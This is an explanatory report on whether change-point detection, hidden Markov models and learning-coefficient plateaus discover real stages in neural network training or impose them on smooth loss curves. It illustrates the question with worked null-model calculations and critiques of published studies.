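# Do segmentation methods discover stages in neural network training or impose them on continuous change?

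## What would make a boundary between training stages real or spurious?

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, over many thousands of small steps. At each step, an algorithm takes a batch of examples, calculates which direction to move the parameters to lower the loss (a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are), and moves them a short way in that direction. A training run is the whole sequence of steps, starting from random parameters. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one step, and a loss curve plots the loss against the number of steps. Loss curves usually fall fast at first and then more and more slowly, often with plateaus or sudden drops.

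Researchers often divide a neural network's training run into stages by applying a segmentation method to a quantity measured throughout training, such as the loss. The method returns boundaries, which are the training steps where one stage ends and the next begins. But it can also return boundaries for a curve that changes smoothly and has no stages, and the list of steps looks the same in both cases.

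### Why researchers divide a run

Some of the reasons for dividing training into stages are practical. Nobody can study thousands of checkpoints closely, so *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses apparent transitions to choose a handful. In the language model Pythia-1B, accuracy on a grammar test rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (word pieces) of training, and the paper examines checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Stages can also be used to compare runs. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and Saphra (2023) trained the same models repeatedly from different random seeds and fitted a hidden Markov model, which describes a process as jumps between a few unobserved states. They identified "detour" states that slow a run down. But a hidden Markov model has only discrete states, so it would also divide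 a steady drift into states.

A misplaced boundary does little harm if it only decides which checkpoints to open, but it does much more if someone intends to intervene there or use it to explain learning. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, looked for the point at which a small language model settles into preferring ungrammatical sentences of certain types, hoping that a different training strategy at that point would help. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, also had a more ambitious use in mind. They drew on biology, where cells of one type pass through the same recognisable stages even though no two cells are exactly alike.

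### What a boundary can be

In the strictest sense, a boundary marks a change in the process that drives learning. Engineers sometimes make such a change on purpose. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a run in which the engineers started a new phase after a first phase of 210,000 steps. They switched to a new mixture of training data, discarded the optimiser's accumulated state and raised the learning rate (which scales the size of each update) from near zero back to its peak over 1,000 steps. The boundary therefore falls at step 210,000, whatever the loss curve looks like.

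The training process can also change while the recipe stays fixed. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of an image classifier from the same starting parameters on the same sequence of batches, and at a chosen step added a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ to one copy's parameters. In one of their networks, a perturbation before roughly step 2,500 led the copies to solutions separated by a ridge of high loss. Later perturbations had far less effect. This is better evidence than the shape of a curve, because it shows that the network responds differently to the same intervention before and after that point. The researchers conjecture that training switches from a chaotic to a stable regime, and how much of a boundary this is depends on how abruptly the sensitivity fades.

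A boundary may instead be a feature of a curve, such as a maximum, a minimum or a slow stretch. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives a clear rule of this sort. For a measured quantity f and a chosen distance Δ, it places the "break" at the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is the point where the slope increases most. Every series of finite length has such a point. Take a loss that decays exponentially, f(t) = e^(−t/τ), with no special moment anywhere. The expression becomes e^(−t/τ) multiplied by a positive constant, so it is largest at the earliest step for which anyone can compute it, and the rule reports a break there. The rule can date a break but it cannot show that there is one.

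The features of a training curve are real, but they don't necessarily mark a change in the underlying process. A ball thrown into the air has a highest point, where its vertical speed is zero, yet the same force acts on it all the way up and down. A plateau in a training curve may be like that, or it may have a cause of its own. *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes plateaus from descents by how fast the loss falls, but it also links the plateaus to places where the gradient nearly vanishes, so its claim rests on more than the shape of the curve.

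Finally, a boundary can be a convention. Manna and colleagues call the first 30% of their checkpoints early and the last 30% late. Because they saved checkpoints more densely near the start, their "early" period covers much less than 30% of the training steps. It makes no sense to ask whether the 30% mark is real, and the convention is fine as long as later readers don't mistake it for a finding.

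The recurring error is to treat a minimum that a method finds in the curve as an event in the network's development. In this report, a boundary is spurious if the method would have drawn one about as often on a process with no change of regime, even if the boundary sits exactly on a true minimum.

### Why continuity does not settle the matter

Training can have real stages even though each update moves the parameters only slightly, because small steps can add up to fast change after a long quiet period. Whether a boundary is real depends on how much shorter the period of fast change is than the quiet period before it.

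As a toy example, suppose a network starts near a saddle, a point where the gradient vanishes although the loss could still fall in some direction. Let x be its distance from the saddle along that direction, with x = 1 marking a completed escape. Close to a simple saddle, x grows at a rate proportional to itself, so x = εe^(λt), where ε is the starting distance and λ the growth rate. The quiet part, up to x = 0.1, takes a time of ln(0.1/ε)/λ. The fast part, from there to x = 1, takes ln(10)/λ, however small ε was. With ε = 0.01 the two parts last equally long, and it would be a stretch to call them separate stages. With ε = 10⁻¹¹ the quiet part lasts ten times as long as the fast one, and the curve looks flat and then appears to jump. The equation is the same in both cases, and x never jumps. A change in the process can therefore be a change in which part of the network is learning, or in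 how fast, and need not involve a new equation or algorithm.

Theory confirms that training can move between saddles in stages in simplified networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) shows that this depends on the scale of the random starting parameters. Some networks start close to a solution and far from any saddle, while those with very small starting values begin near a saddle and later visit another, producing plateaus in the loss. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) describes learning curves that are close to staircases. The theoretical support is weaker for networks used in practice. According to *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026), the same stages appear "less exactly" in nonlinear and attention-based models, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) says that establishing such dynamics over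 a whole run remains an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

So researchers have to measure the separation. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and Mestre, 2026) found that changes in the pattern of active units died down about three times earlier than changes in the weights. A factor of three leaves plenty of room for overlap, and there is no agreed threshold for how large the ratio must be to justify the word "stage". The popular term "phase transition" does not supply a threshold either. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) treats the term as a metaphor for qualitative change, since deep learning operates far from thermodynamic equilibrium.

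A smooth loss curve isn't reliable evidence that training has no stages, either. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) points out that a loss curve for a whole dataset shows only the breakthroughs general enough to move it, and many sharp changes in small groups of examples could average out to a gentle slope. Several skills that each follow an S-shaped learning curve can also overlap and produce bumps that don't correspond to any one skill.

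### From "discover or impose" to error rates

It is hard to determine directly whether a segmentation method discovers stages or imposes them, but we can measure the method's errors. The first to measure is false positives, the boundaries a method draws when there are none to find. Counting them requires a null model, which is a specified process of smooth or random change without stages.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A method draws five boundaries on a loss curve. A researcher fits a single smooth, falling curve to the same data, then makes 200 surrogate curves by adding fresh random noise to it each time, matching the size of the noise in the run. She runs the method on each surrogate with unchanged settings. The table shows two possible results.

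| Boundaries drawn on a surrogate | Surrogates, outcome A | Surrogates, outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 151 |
| 1 | 4 | 38 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 36 | 2 |
| 4 | 66 | 0 |
| 5 | 54 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 30 | 0 |

In outcome A, 120 of the 200 surrogates give four or five boundaries, and 84 of the 200 (42%) give five or more. Smooth decline and noise alone therefore produce about as many boundaries as the five on the real curve. The run may still have stages, and one or two of the five boundaries may mark them, but the count is not evidence of this and can't be used to identify which ones. In outcome B, no surrogate gives more than three boundaries, so the five on the real curve need an explanation. One possible explanation is that the run has stages. Another is that the null model was too simple, for instance because the noise in the real run is correlated from one checkpoint to the next and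 the simulated noise was not.

A method that never draws a boundary makes no false positives, so researchers also need to measure how often a method detects real stages. This requires a synthetic control, meaning data or a network built so that they know the right answer. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, came close to this with image encoders trained on synthetic images. Because he knew the factors that had generated the images, he could see when an encoder abruptly lost part of what it had learned. He then ran three standard change-point methods on signals that don't require knowing those factors, with alarm thresholds set on separate control runs. The best combination of signal and method, picked after the fact, raised an alarm within ten epochs (an epoch is a fixed block of training) in 9 of 26 declines, and the best combinations also raised alarms in some runs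 without a decline. Better signals or thresholds might improve these results, but one would expect a change-point method to catch an abrupt and lasting loss.

Statisticians usually score both kinds of error together. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) counts a true change as found if the method places a boundary fewer than M samples away from it. Precision is the number of changes found divided by the number of boundaries drawn, and recall is the number found divided by the number of true changes. In a training run the samples are checkpoints, which are often unevenly spaced, so the same M can span fifty steps in one place and many thousands in another. The scores also require a known set of true changes. *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020) uses the judgement of human annotators, which is reasonable for a general benchmark but would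 be circular here, because a person who marks stages by eye may also be imposing them.

A method can also be right that something changed but wrong about when. Manna and colleagues applied two change-point methods to the same checkpoints from a training run of about 30,800 steps, using slightly different versions of the gap between the model's scores for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For nine sentence types on which the model was late to prefer the grammatical version, one method placed the change at step 20,367 on average and the other at step 6,994. An explanation that fits one of these dates is unlikely to fit the other.

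The last test is robustness, meaning whether the boundaries survive a change of settings. Hoogland and colleagues report that theirs are sensitive to the intervals between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the time axis is linear or logarithmic, and how flat a stretch must be to count as flat. Once someone has fixed these settings, the procedure runs without further human judgement. That makes it repeatable, but it doesn't show that the boundaries are real. Agreement between random seeds is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if every run produces a smooth curve of similar shape, a method will put a spurious boundary in about the same place each time.

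### Three methods and two small transformers

This report refers to three segmentation methods. One of them, change-point detection, splits a series where its mean, slope or distribution appears to change. It typically places boundaries to minimize variation within segments, often with a penalty for each extra boundary.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around a checkpoint, which is roughly how many ways the parameters can change without raising the loss. A higher value means a more complex model. Researchers estimate the LLC at many checkpoints, smooth the curve and place boundaries at its plateaus.

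Trajectory PCA records a model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at successive checkpoints and uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which those outputs vary most. Training then appears as a curve in two or three dimensions, and sharp turns in the curve are candidate boundaries.

The recurring example is a study of two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Hoogland and colleagues posted it as a preprint in 2024 and published a revised version in a journal in 2025. Both networks acquire in-context learning, the ability to do better at a task by using examples in the input, with no change to the parameters. One is a two-layer language model with 3,355,016 parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used every tenth checkpoint for most of the analysis.

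The other network, with 51,717 parameters, learns linear regression in context. Each input sequence contains up to eight pairs (x, y), where x consists of four numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights differ between sequences, so the network has to infer them from earlier pairs to predict the next y. The run lasted 500,000 steps, but only 190 checkpoints were kept: 100 at equal intervals and 90 at logarithmic intervals, which are closer together near the start.

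The preprint takes its boundaries from LLC plateaus and uses trajectory PCA to corroborate them, while the journal version divides training by the LLC alone. Both report five stages for each network. The language model trained at a constant learning rate, but the regression model's learning rate rose until step 250,000, halfway through training, and then fell. A boundary at that step could reflect the learning-rate schedule, but the nearest reported boundaries are well away from it, at steps 126,000 and 320,000.

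## What does change-point detection do to a smooth loss curve?

Statisticians began working on change-point detection in the 1950s to help factories detect shifts in the average of some measured quality. The standard methods still suit data that stays at one level, jumps, and stays at another. Loss curves seldom do this because they slope almost everywhere, and a method built for jumps represents a slope as a series of flat segments with jumps between them.

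### How the standard method works

The method needs a cost function, a penalty and a search procedure. The cost measures how far a segment departs from a simple description, usually as the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean. For example, the six loss values 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 have a mean of 1.5 and a cost of 1.54 as one segment. A boundary after the third value gives two segments with a cost of 0.02 each, which lowers the total cost by 1.50.

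Cost alone can't determine how many boundaries to draw, because it falls to zero when every point has its own segment. The method therefore adds a penalty b for each segment and minimizes the total. In the example, it draws the boundary if b is below 1.50. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* warns that the method returns noise as change points if the penalty is too small and misses real changes if it is too large. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds p ln n for each change, where n is the number of data points and p is the number of parameters that a change adds. If the new mean and the boundary's position count as two parameters, then b = 2σ² ln n for squared-error cost and noise of standard deviation σ.

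That leaves the search. There are 2^(n−1) ways to cut n points into segments, far too many to try. Binary segmentation finds the best single boundary, keeps it if it saves more than the penalty, and repeats the procedure on each half. It is fast, but an early cut can be a bad one and the method never takes it back. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe an exact alternative. Let F(s) be the lowest total for the first s points. Whatever the best segmentation is, it has a last boundary at some earlier point t, so

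F(s) = min over t of [F(t) + cost of points t+1 to s + b].

A computer can calculate F(s) in order from s = 1 to s = n. Killick and colleagues' method, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), also discards candidates for the last boundary as it goes. If F(t) plus the cost of points t+1 to s is at least F(s), then a last boundary at s will do at least as well as one at t for every later endpoint, so PELT can discard t.

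The pruning makes PELT fast when the number of change points grows with the length of the data. Killick and colleagues note that the number need not grow when someone samples a fixed period more often. Saving more checkpoints from the same training run is sampling of this kind, so PELT may be slow there, but it still finds the exact minimum. Any boundaries it draws on a smooth curve are therefore not caused by an inexact search.

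### Two assumptions that a loss curve breaks

Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020) write in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* that almost all methods for detecting changes in the mean assume a constant mean between changes and noise that is independent from one point to the next. The default penalties have good theoretical properties under these assumptions.

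Training violates the first assumption because the optimiser keeps lowering the loss. The second is also doubtful because neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same parameters, so if the loss is slightly above its trend at one checkpoint, it will probably still be above it at the next. Smoothing a curve before segmenting it adds more correlation.

### A straight line in seventeen pieces

The effect of a slope is easy to calculate. Suppose that a metric changes in a perfectly straight line, by a total of R over n checkpoints, and cut the line into K equal segments. Within each segment the metric covers a range of R/K, and values spread evenly over a range of width w have a variance of w²/12. The squared error over all n checkpoints is therefore nR²/(12K²). With a penalty of b per segment, the total is

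nR²/(12K²) + bK,

and setting its derivative to zero gives

K = (nR²/6b)^(1/3).

Take 1,000 checkpoints, a total change of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The BIC penalty is b = 2(0.05²)ln(1000), or about 0.0345, and K comes to 16.9. The method cuts a line with no stages into about 17 segments. Neighbouring segments differ in level by 0.059, which is hardly more than the noise. (Noise also affects the count a little. Each additional mean absorbs about σ² of it, which in effect lowers the penalty and raises K to 17.3.)

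Binary segmentation gives nearly the same answer. Its first cut, at the midpoint, reduces the squared error by nR²/16 = 62.5, about 1,800 times the penalty. In each later round, the reduction per cut is an eighth of what it was in the round before: 7.8, then 0.98, 0.12 and 0.015. Only the last of these is below the penalty, so the procedure stops at 16 segments unless noise makes a further cut worthwhile.

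Better data increases K. It rises to 33 with 10,000 checkpoints from the same run, and to 49 with the original 1,000 checkpoints but noise of 0.01 instead of 0.05. A researcher who measures a smooth run more carefully will find more "stages" in it, because precise data makes the misfit between a slope and a flat segment easier to detect. The method correctly rejects a constant mean, but this rejection isn't evidence of stages.

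A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem. The penalty b would have to exceed 62.5 to leave the line in one piece, and a penalty that large would also hide real jumps. In an otherwise flat series of n = 1,000 points with a jump of height J at the midpoint, splitting at the jump reduces the squared error by nJ²/4. The method would therefore miss any such jump smaller than 0.5, which is half the total change in the sloping example.

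The same reasoning applies locally on a curve. Where the slope is s per checkpoint, the best segment length is about (6b/s²)^(1/3), so the boundaries are closest together where the loss falls fastest. If a loss decays exponentially from 1 towards 0 with a time constant of 200 checkpoints, again with 1,000 checkpoints and noise of 0.05, the method cuts it into roughly 14 segments, with half the boundaries in the first 200 checkpoints. Someone who didn't know how the curve was made might well conclude that the network goes through several short early stages and then a few long ones. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) notes that even without a slope, false positives are most likely near the ends of a series.

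### Sloping segments and the choice of axes

One fix is to fit a sloping line to each segment instead of a constant, and draw a boundary where the slope or level changes. A straight decline then needs no boundaries. But loss curves usually aren't straight, and many are close to a power law, in which the loss is proportional to the number of steps raised to a negative power.

Take a loss of √(10/t), measured at every step t from 10 to 1,000. It falls from 1 to 0.1, and it has no special moments. Let the noise be 0.01, and set the penalty at 3σ² ln n for sloping segments, since each has a slope as well as a level and a position. The number of segments now depends on the axes:

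| Type of segment | Time axis | Loss axis | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | linear or logarithmic | linear | about 31 |
| Sloping | linear | linear | about 8 |
| Sloping | logarithmic | linear | about 5 |
| Sloping | logarithmic | logarithmic | 1 |

Changing the time axis from linear to logarithmic doesn't affect a fit with constant segments, because the fitting error depends only on the loss values and their order. The choice of checkpoints does affect it, because it changes which loss values are included. With sloping segments, changing the axis can affect the fit, because a sloping line on a linear axis becomes a curve on a logarithmic one.

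On linear axes, the seven false boundaries between the eight segments fall near steps 18, 32, 56, 100, 178, 316 and 562, each about 1.8 times the one before. The ratio is constant because a power law has the same shape at every scale and, for this exponent, segments with the same ratio of end step to start step have exactly the same squared error. The result looks like a series of stages, each longer than the last, which is also how people tend to describe training.

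On logarithmic axes, a pure power law is a straight line and the boundaries disappear. But a language model's loss levels off above zero, because text can't be predicted perfectly. If we add a constant of 0.3 to the example, the slope on logarithmic axes shrinks from −0.38 at the start to −0.13 at the end. The curve bends again, and at this noise level a boundary reduces the fitting error by much more than the penalty for adding it. Subtracting the constant would straighten the curve, but its value would have to be known, and estimating it from the same run requires assuming the smooth shape that is in question. Logarithmic axes are also not a neutral default, because they bend a loss that falls by the same amount at every step, which would be straight on linear axes.

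Sloping segments have two further weaknesses. According to *Detecting A Single Change-point*, if a curve has several changes of slope and a method fits only one, its estimate may match none of them. Binary segmentation starts by fitting exactly one. The theoretical guarantees are also limited. The most general ones that *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* describes require the explanatory variables to be stationary within each segment, but the explanatory variable on a training curve is the step number, which always increases. They also exclude noise that behaves like a random walk.

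### Noise that persists between checkpoints

Change-point detection can find false boundaries even in a flat curve if the noise is autocorrelated, meaning that each value tends to resemble the one before. The simplest model of such noise is the first-order autoregressive process, AR(1), in which the noise at each point equals φ times the previous noise plus an independent random shock. When φ = 0, the noise is independent. As φ approaches 1, the noise stays above or below average for longer, so a stretch of it starts to look like a new level.

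Averaging removes autocorrelated noise slowly. Over a long segment, the variance of the mean is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be with independent noise of the same variance, or 3 times for φ = 0.5 and 19 times for φ = 0.9. Suppose a series has 1,000 points with a constant mean, and we test a single boundary fixed in advance at the midpoint. The boundary improves the fit by more than the BIC penalty in about 0.02% of series with independent noise, about 3% with φ = 0.5, and about 39% with φ = 0.9. A real search tries every position and keeps the best, so its false-positive rate is even higher.

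A common way of estimating the noise makes this worse. Analysts often estimate σ from the differences between neighbouring points, because a slow trend hardly affects them. But autocorrelated noise also changes little between neighbouring points, so the estimate is too low. With φ = 0.9, the estimated variance is a tenth of the true one. This makes the penalty ten times too small and raises the chance of a false boundary at the midpoint from 39% to about 79%.

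Simulations show the same tendency. *Multiple change point detection based on Hodrick-Prescott and $l_1$ filtering method* (2025), a paper on random-walk data, applied PELT to 1,000 simulated series without change points. PELT found an average of 18.8 per series, and never fewer than 16. Two methods that first filter out a trend averaged 4.3 and 5.7. The PELT counts are limited evidence about PELT in general, because the penalty was fixed at 1. PELT found 19 change points in most of the series, which suggests that it placed a boundary nearly everywhere its settings allowed. The results for the filtering methods are more informative, because these methods were designed for this kind of data and still averaged more than four false change points per series.

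*Generalised mixed effects models for changepoint analysis of biomedical time series data* (2024) reports that autocorrelation generally inflates false positives in methods that don't account for it, and its own simulations showed the same effect. In simulations from *Computing Valid p-value for Optimal Changepoint by Selective Inference using Dynamic Programming* (2020), the false-positive rate of an established method called SMUCE rose with the degree of correlation, while the rate for the paper's own test stayed under 5% in every case. That test uses selective inference, which corrects a p-value for the analyst having chosen the boundary by looking at the same data. This is useful for training curves, where nobody specifies the boundaries in advance, but the experiment concerned correlated noise and doesn't show how the test would behave on a steady slope.

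*Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) describes two main remedies for autocorrelation. One is to include it in the change-point model. The other is to remove it first, by predicting each point from the previous ones and searching the prediction errors for changes. Both require an estimate of the autocorrelation, but a good estimate requires knowing where the jumps are, which is what the analyst is trying to find. A real jump makes neighbouring points look more alike, so an analyst who ignores it will overestimate the correlation, and one who assumes too many jumps will underestimate it. *Segmentation and Estimation of Change-point Models* (2016) found in preliminary studies that corrections could control false positives under certain conditions, but that this problem substantially reduced their power to detect real changes.

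Romano and colleagues address drift and autocorrelation together. They illustrate the problem with about 4,000 measurements of rock structure from a probe lowered down a borehole, where an abrupt change should indicate a new layer of rock. A standard method drew far too many boundaries, and still drew too many after the penalty for each boundary was raised to allow for autocorrelation. Their method, DeCAFS, treats the underlying level as a random walk with occasional jumps and the noise as AR(1). It penalizes a small movement of the level in proportion to its square and a large one by a fixed amount. It reports a change point only where the fixed penalty is smaller, so a jump must be large compared with the ordinary drift to count as a boundary.

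DeCAFS is better suited to studying training because its model allows for gradual change. But it models that change as a random walk, which is as likely to rise as fall, whereas a loss curve mostly falls. Anyone using DeCAFS on training data should therefore first check how many change points it finds on a smooth decline.

### Why a hidden Markov model cuts drift into states

Some researchers segment several metrics at once with a hidden Markov model, as Hu and colleagues did to find "detour" states. In the usual version, each state has a fixed mean and spread for each metric, and the probabilities of moving between states are also fixed. An algorithm adjusts these numbers to make the observed series as likely as possible.

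In this model, the metrics scatter around a constant within each state, so it can only describe steady movement as a series of states. For the straight line from before, a one-state model has to treat the whole rise as scatter, with a variance of 1/12 + 0.05² = 0.0858. Five states, each covering a fifth of the run, reduce the variance within a state to 0.0058, which raises the log-likelihood of the 1,000 points by (1000/2) ln(0.0858/0.0058), or about 1,340. The BIC penalty for the additional parameters offsets only about 110 of this gain, and the four moves between states offset about 25. Five states are therefore much better than one by BIC, and about seven are best. Choosing the number of states by BIC doesn't protect against spurious ones, because none of the models it compares allows steady change within a state.

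Hu and colleagues came close to running this experiment on real networks. They trained an image classifier, ResNet18, 40 times on CIFAR-100 and described its learning as smooth and insensitive to the random seed. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to 14 statistics of the weights, choosing the number of states by BIC on held-out runs. The Markov model divided the training into five states, which all 40 runs visited in the same order. The average size of the weights rose steadily across every transition, and the researchers noted that the dynamics were similar from state to state. When they gave the Markov model only one of the statistics, the overall norm of the weights, it used ten states.

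They report that one-statistic model and a clustering method that ignores checkpoint order as baselines. Neither is a null model of smooth change, so we can't tell how many of the five states smooth drift alone would have produced. The straight-line calculation suggests that it could have produced all five.

The case for the states is stronger where runs take different routes. On modular addition, a small arithmetic task, some runs visited states that others skipped, and the share of time spent in each state predicted how long a run took to converge, with an R² of 0.98. For the smooth image classifier, the R² was 0.09, which is no better than chance. Removing two stabilising components from the image network split its single path in two, with runs converging after about 3,500 steps on average on one path and about 7,300 on the other. The model does pick up real differences between runs, but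 that doesn't make the states discrete. If the norm of the weights separates fast runs from slow ones, dividing it into five bands and counting the checkpoints in each would preserve much of the same information.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the same approach to language models. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size, and saved 154 checkpoints over 143,000 steps. To make the sizes comparable they fixed the number of states at five, which was close to the best BIC value for every size. For the smallest model the transitions came on average at steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000. After the first one, then, the states lasted 33,000, 34,000, 36,000 and 35,000 steps. A five-state model would produce nearly equal lengths like these on a steady drift. The other sizes are less regular: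 the 160-million-parameter model switched at steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, which would suit a drift that is faster early on.

The paper's text places the second and third transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but its results table places them between steps 18,000 and 73,000 for every size. The discrepancy matters because the paper matches these transitions to phases of learning identified in test scores.

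Except at the largest model size, the transition steps varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of at most 3,500 steps. But agreement between seeds is weak evidence here too, since all the runs shared a learning-rate schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues also caution that the early transitions may be too consistent across seeds to show whether they are related to circuits forming inside the network, and they suggest experiments that intervene in training. Their main text doesn't compare the states with those from a smooth null.

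Their strongest result concerns two runs of the 410-million-parameter model whose loss spiked and whose test scores dropped. Only these two runs returned to an earlier state of the hidden Markov model, and they left the usual sequence of states well before their scores fell. A smooth drift wouldn't produce this pattern. The result supports using hidden Markov models to pick out abnormal runs, but has little bearing on whether normal runs have five stages.

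### Two-phase studies and regime detectors

Other recent studies divide training into only two or three parts. Zhou and colleagues perturbed copies of a network to see whether they would drift apart. They chose the dividing point from plots of the distance between parameters at different times. In VGG-16, the distance peaked at step 2,500 regardless of which earlier checkpoint they measured from, and they called this the inflection point. In ResNet-20, they put it at "around" steps 100 to 500, a range wide enough to suggest a gradual transition. They located the point by inspection, without a change-point test or a smooth null, so the evidence for it has to come from the perturbation experiment.

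In *Leap+Verify*, McEntire (2026) wanted to save computation by predicting a network's future weights, so he needed to know when prediction would work. Every 50 steps he recorded a model's internal activations on 100 fixed sentences and compared them with the previous recording. He labelled training "stable" if the similarity was above an upper threshold, "chaotic" if it was below a lower one, and "transition" in between. He set the thresholds using initial training runs, not a null model of smooth change.

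Any similarity that rises smoothly from a low value to a high one will pass through these three regimes in this order. In McEntire's runs it had an obvious reason to rise, because the learning rate declined after 100 steps of warm-up and the model therefore changed less between recordings. He reports that the boundary between the chaotic and transition regimes agreed within 50 steps across five seeds, but checkpoints were 50 steps apart, so the data could not have shown a finer difference. The labels did have practical value, though labels can be useful without marking distinct stages. In the smaller of his two models, a simple extrapolation five steps ahead improved the loss in 24% of attempts in the stable regime and 9% in the transition regime.

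Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Point-weighting Curriculum Learning*, build a phase boundary into the training method. Their algorithm gives each training example a weight and calls an example hard if its loss is above a chosen threshold. Training is in its early phase while hard examples hold more than half of the total weight, and in its later phase once they hold less. At that point, the algorithm shifts its emphasis from easy examples to hard ones. The researchers report that cutoffs other than one half usually gave worse results, which is a good reason to keep that cutoff. But the hard examples' share of the weight would cross one half even if it declined smoothly from above that value to below it, so the crossing isn't evidence that learning has two phases.

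## How are stages read from plateaus in the learning coefficient, and would smooth change produce them?

Change-point methods can be applied to any series, whether or not there is reason to expect stages in it. The plateau method uses only the local learning coefficient (LLC), and there is a theory of why flat stretches in the LLC might matter. If the theory applies to training, a plateau is better evidence of a stage than a change point in the loss.

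### What the coefficient measures

Suppose that w* is a set of parameters at a minimum of the loss. Some nearby parameters have a loss within a small margin ε of the minimum, and they fill a volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks approximately as

V(ε) = c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases, so that the logarithm drops out. The exponent λ is the LLC.

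With a single parameter w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The volume of this region is 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum and has an LLC of 1/4. A parameter with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, their contributions add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1. If the loss is quadratic in all d parameters, the LLC is d/2, and any degeneracy makes it smaller.

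Steepness doesn't change the exponent. For example, a loss of 100w² gives a volume of 0.2ε^(1/2), where the exponent is still 1/2. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the 2025 journal version of their study, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues therefore advise against picturing the LLC as the width of a basin.

### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in millions of dimensions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced an estimator that uses random sampling instead. A sampler starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps. The gradient of the loss pulls it downhill, random noise pushes it around, and a spring-like force pulls it back towards the checkpoint. After enough steps, it visits parameters w with a probability proportional to

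exp[−nβ ℓ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²],

where ℓ is the loss, n is the number of data examples, β is an inverse temperature and γ is the strength of the spring. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampler − loss at the checkpoint).

The case with no spring and m = 1 shows why this works. The amount of parameter space with excess loss close to ε is proportional to the derivative of V(ε), which is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampler's excess loss therefore has a probability density proportional to ε^(λ−1)e^(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. A degenerate landscape has more parameter space at low loss, so the sampler's average loss stays closer to the minimum.

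For the two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 samplers for 200 steps at each checkpoint, with nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100. At this setting, a change of 1 in the LLC corresponds to a change of only 0.046 in the sampler's average excess loss.

Researchers can check estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) in deep linear networks, which have layers but no nonlinear units, because there are known values to compare them with. *The Local Learning Coefficient* found the estimates accurate in such networks with up to 100 million parameters, at minima that were either constructed or found by training. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) adds that the known value is the global learning coefficient, which is the smallest LLC among the best solutions. The global value should be close to the LLC at the minimum being tested, but that isn't certain.

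The spring makes the estimate depend on something that the LLC itself ignores. Along a direction where the loss is aw²/2, with a as the curvature, the sampler's position has a variance of 1/(nβa + γ). The direction therefore contributes

½ × nβa/(nβa + γ)

to the estimate. Its true contribution is ½ for any positive a. The estimate comes close to this only where a is much larger than γ/nβ, and much flatter directions contribute almost nothing. The contribution reaches half its true value at a curvature of 4.6 with the settings for the language model, and 0.2 with those for the regression model. In effect, the estimator counts the directions whose curvature is above a threshold, and the threshold depends on the researcher's settings.

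This may partly explain why the estimates are so small. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports LLC estimates in the hundreds for the Pythia language models, which have millions to billions of parameters.

### Why a plateau might separate two stages

The argument for using plateaus comes from Bayesian inference, in which a learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters and updates the probabilities as data arrives. Each region around a minimum has a free energy, which is approximately

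F = nℓ + λ ln n,

and nearly all of the probability goes to the region where F is lowest. Here n is the number of examples that the learner has seen.

Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A's but an LLC 10 higher. At first A has the lower free energy, because B's lower loss subtracts only 0.01n from its free energy, while its higher LLC adds 10 ln n. The two free energies become equal at about n = 9,100. The odds shift abruptly, from 100 to 1 in favour of A at about 8,600 examples to 100 to 1 in favour of B at about 9,600. The LLC of a typical set of parameters would stay level, rise by 10 and become level again. If ordinary training worked like this, a level stretch in the LLC would mean that the network had settled near one solution before moving to another.

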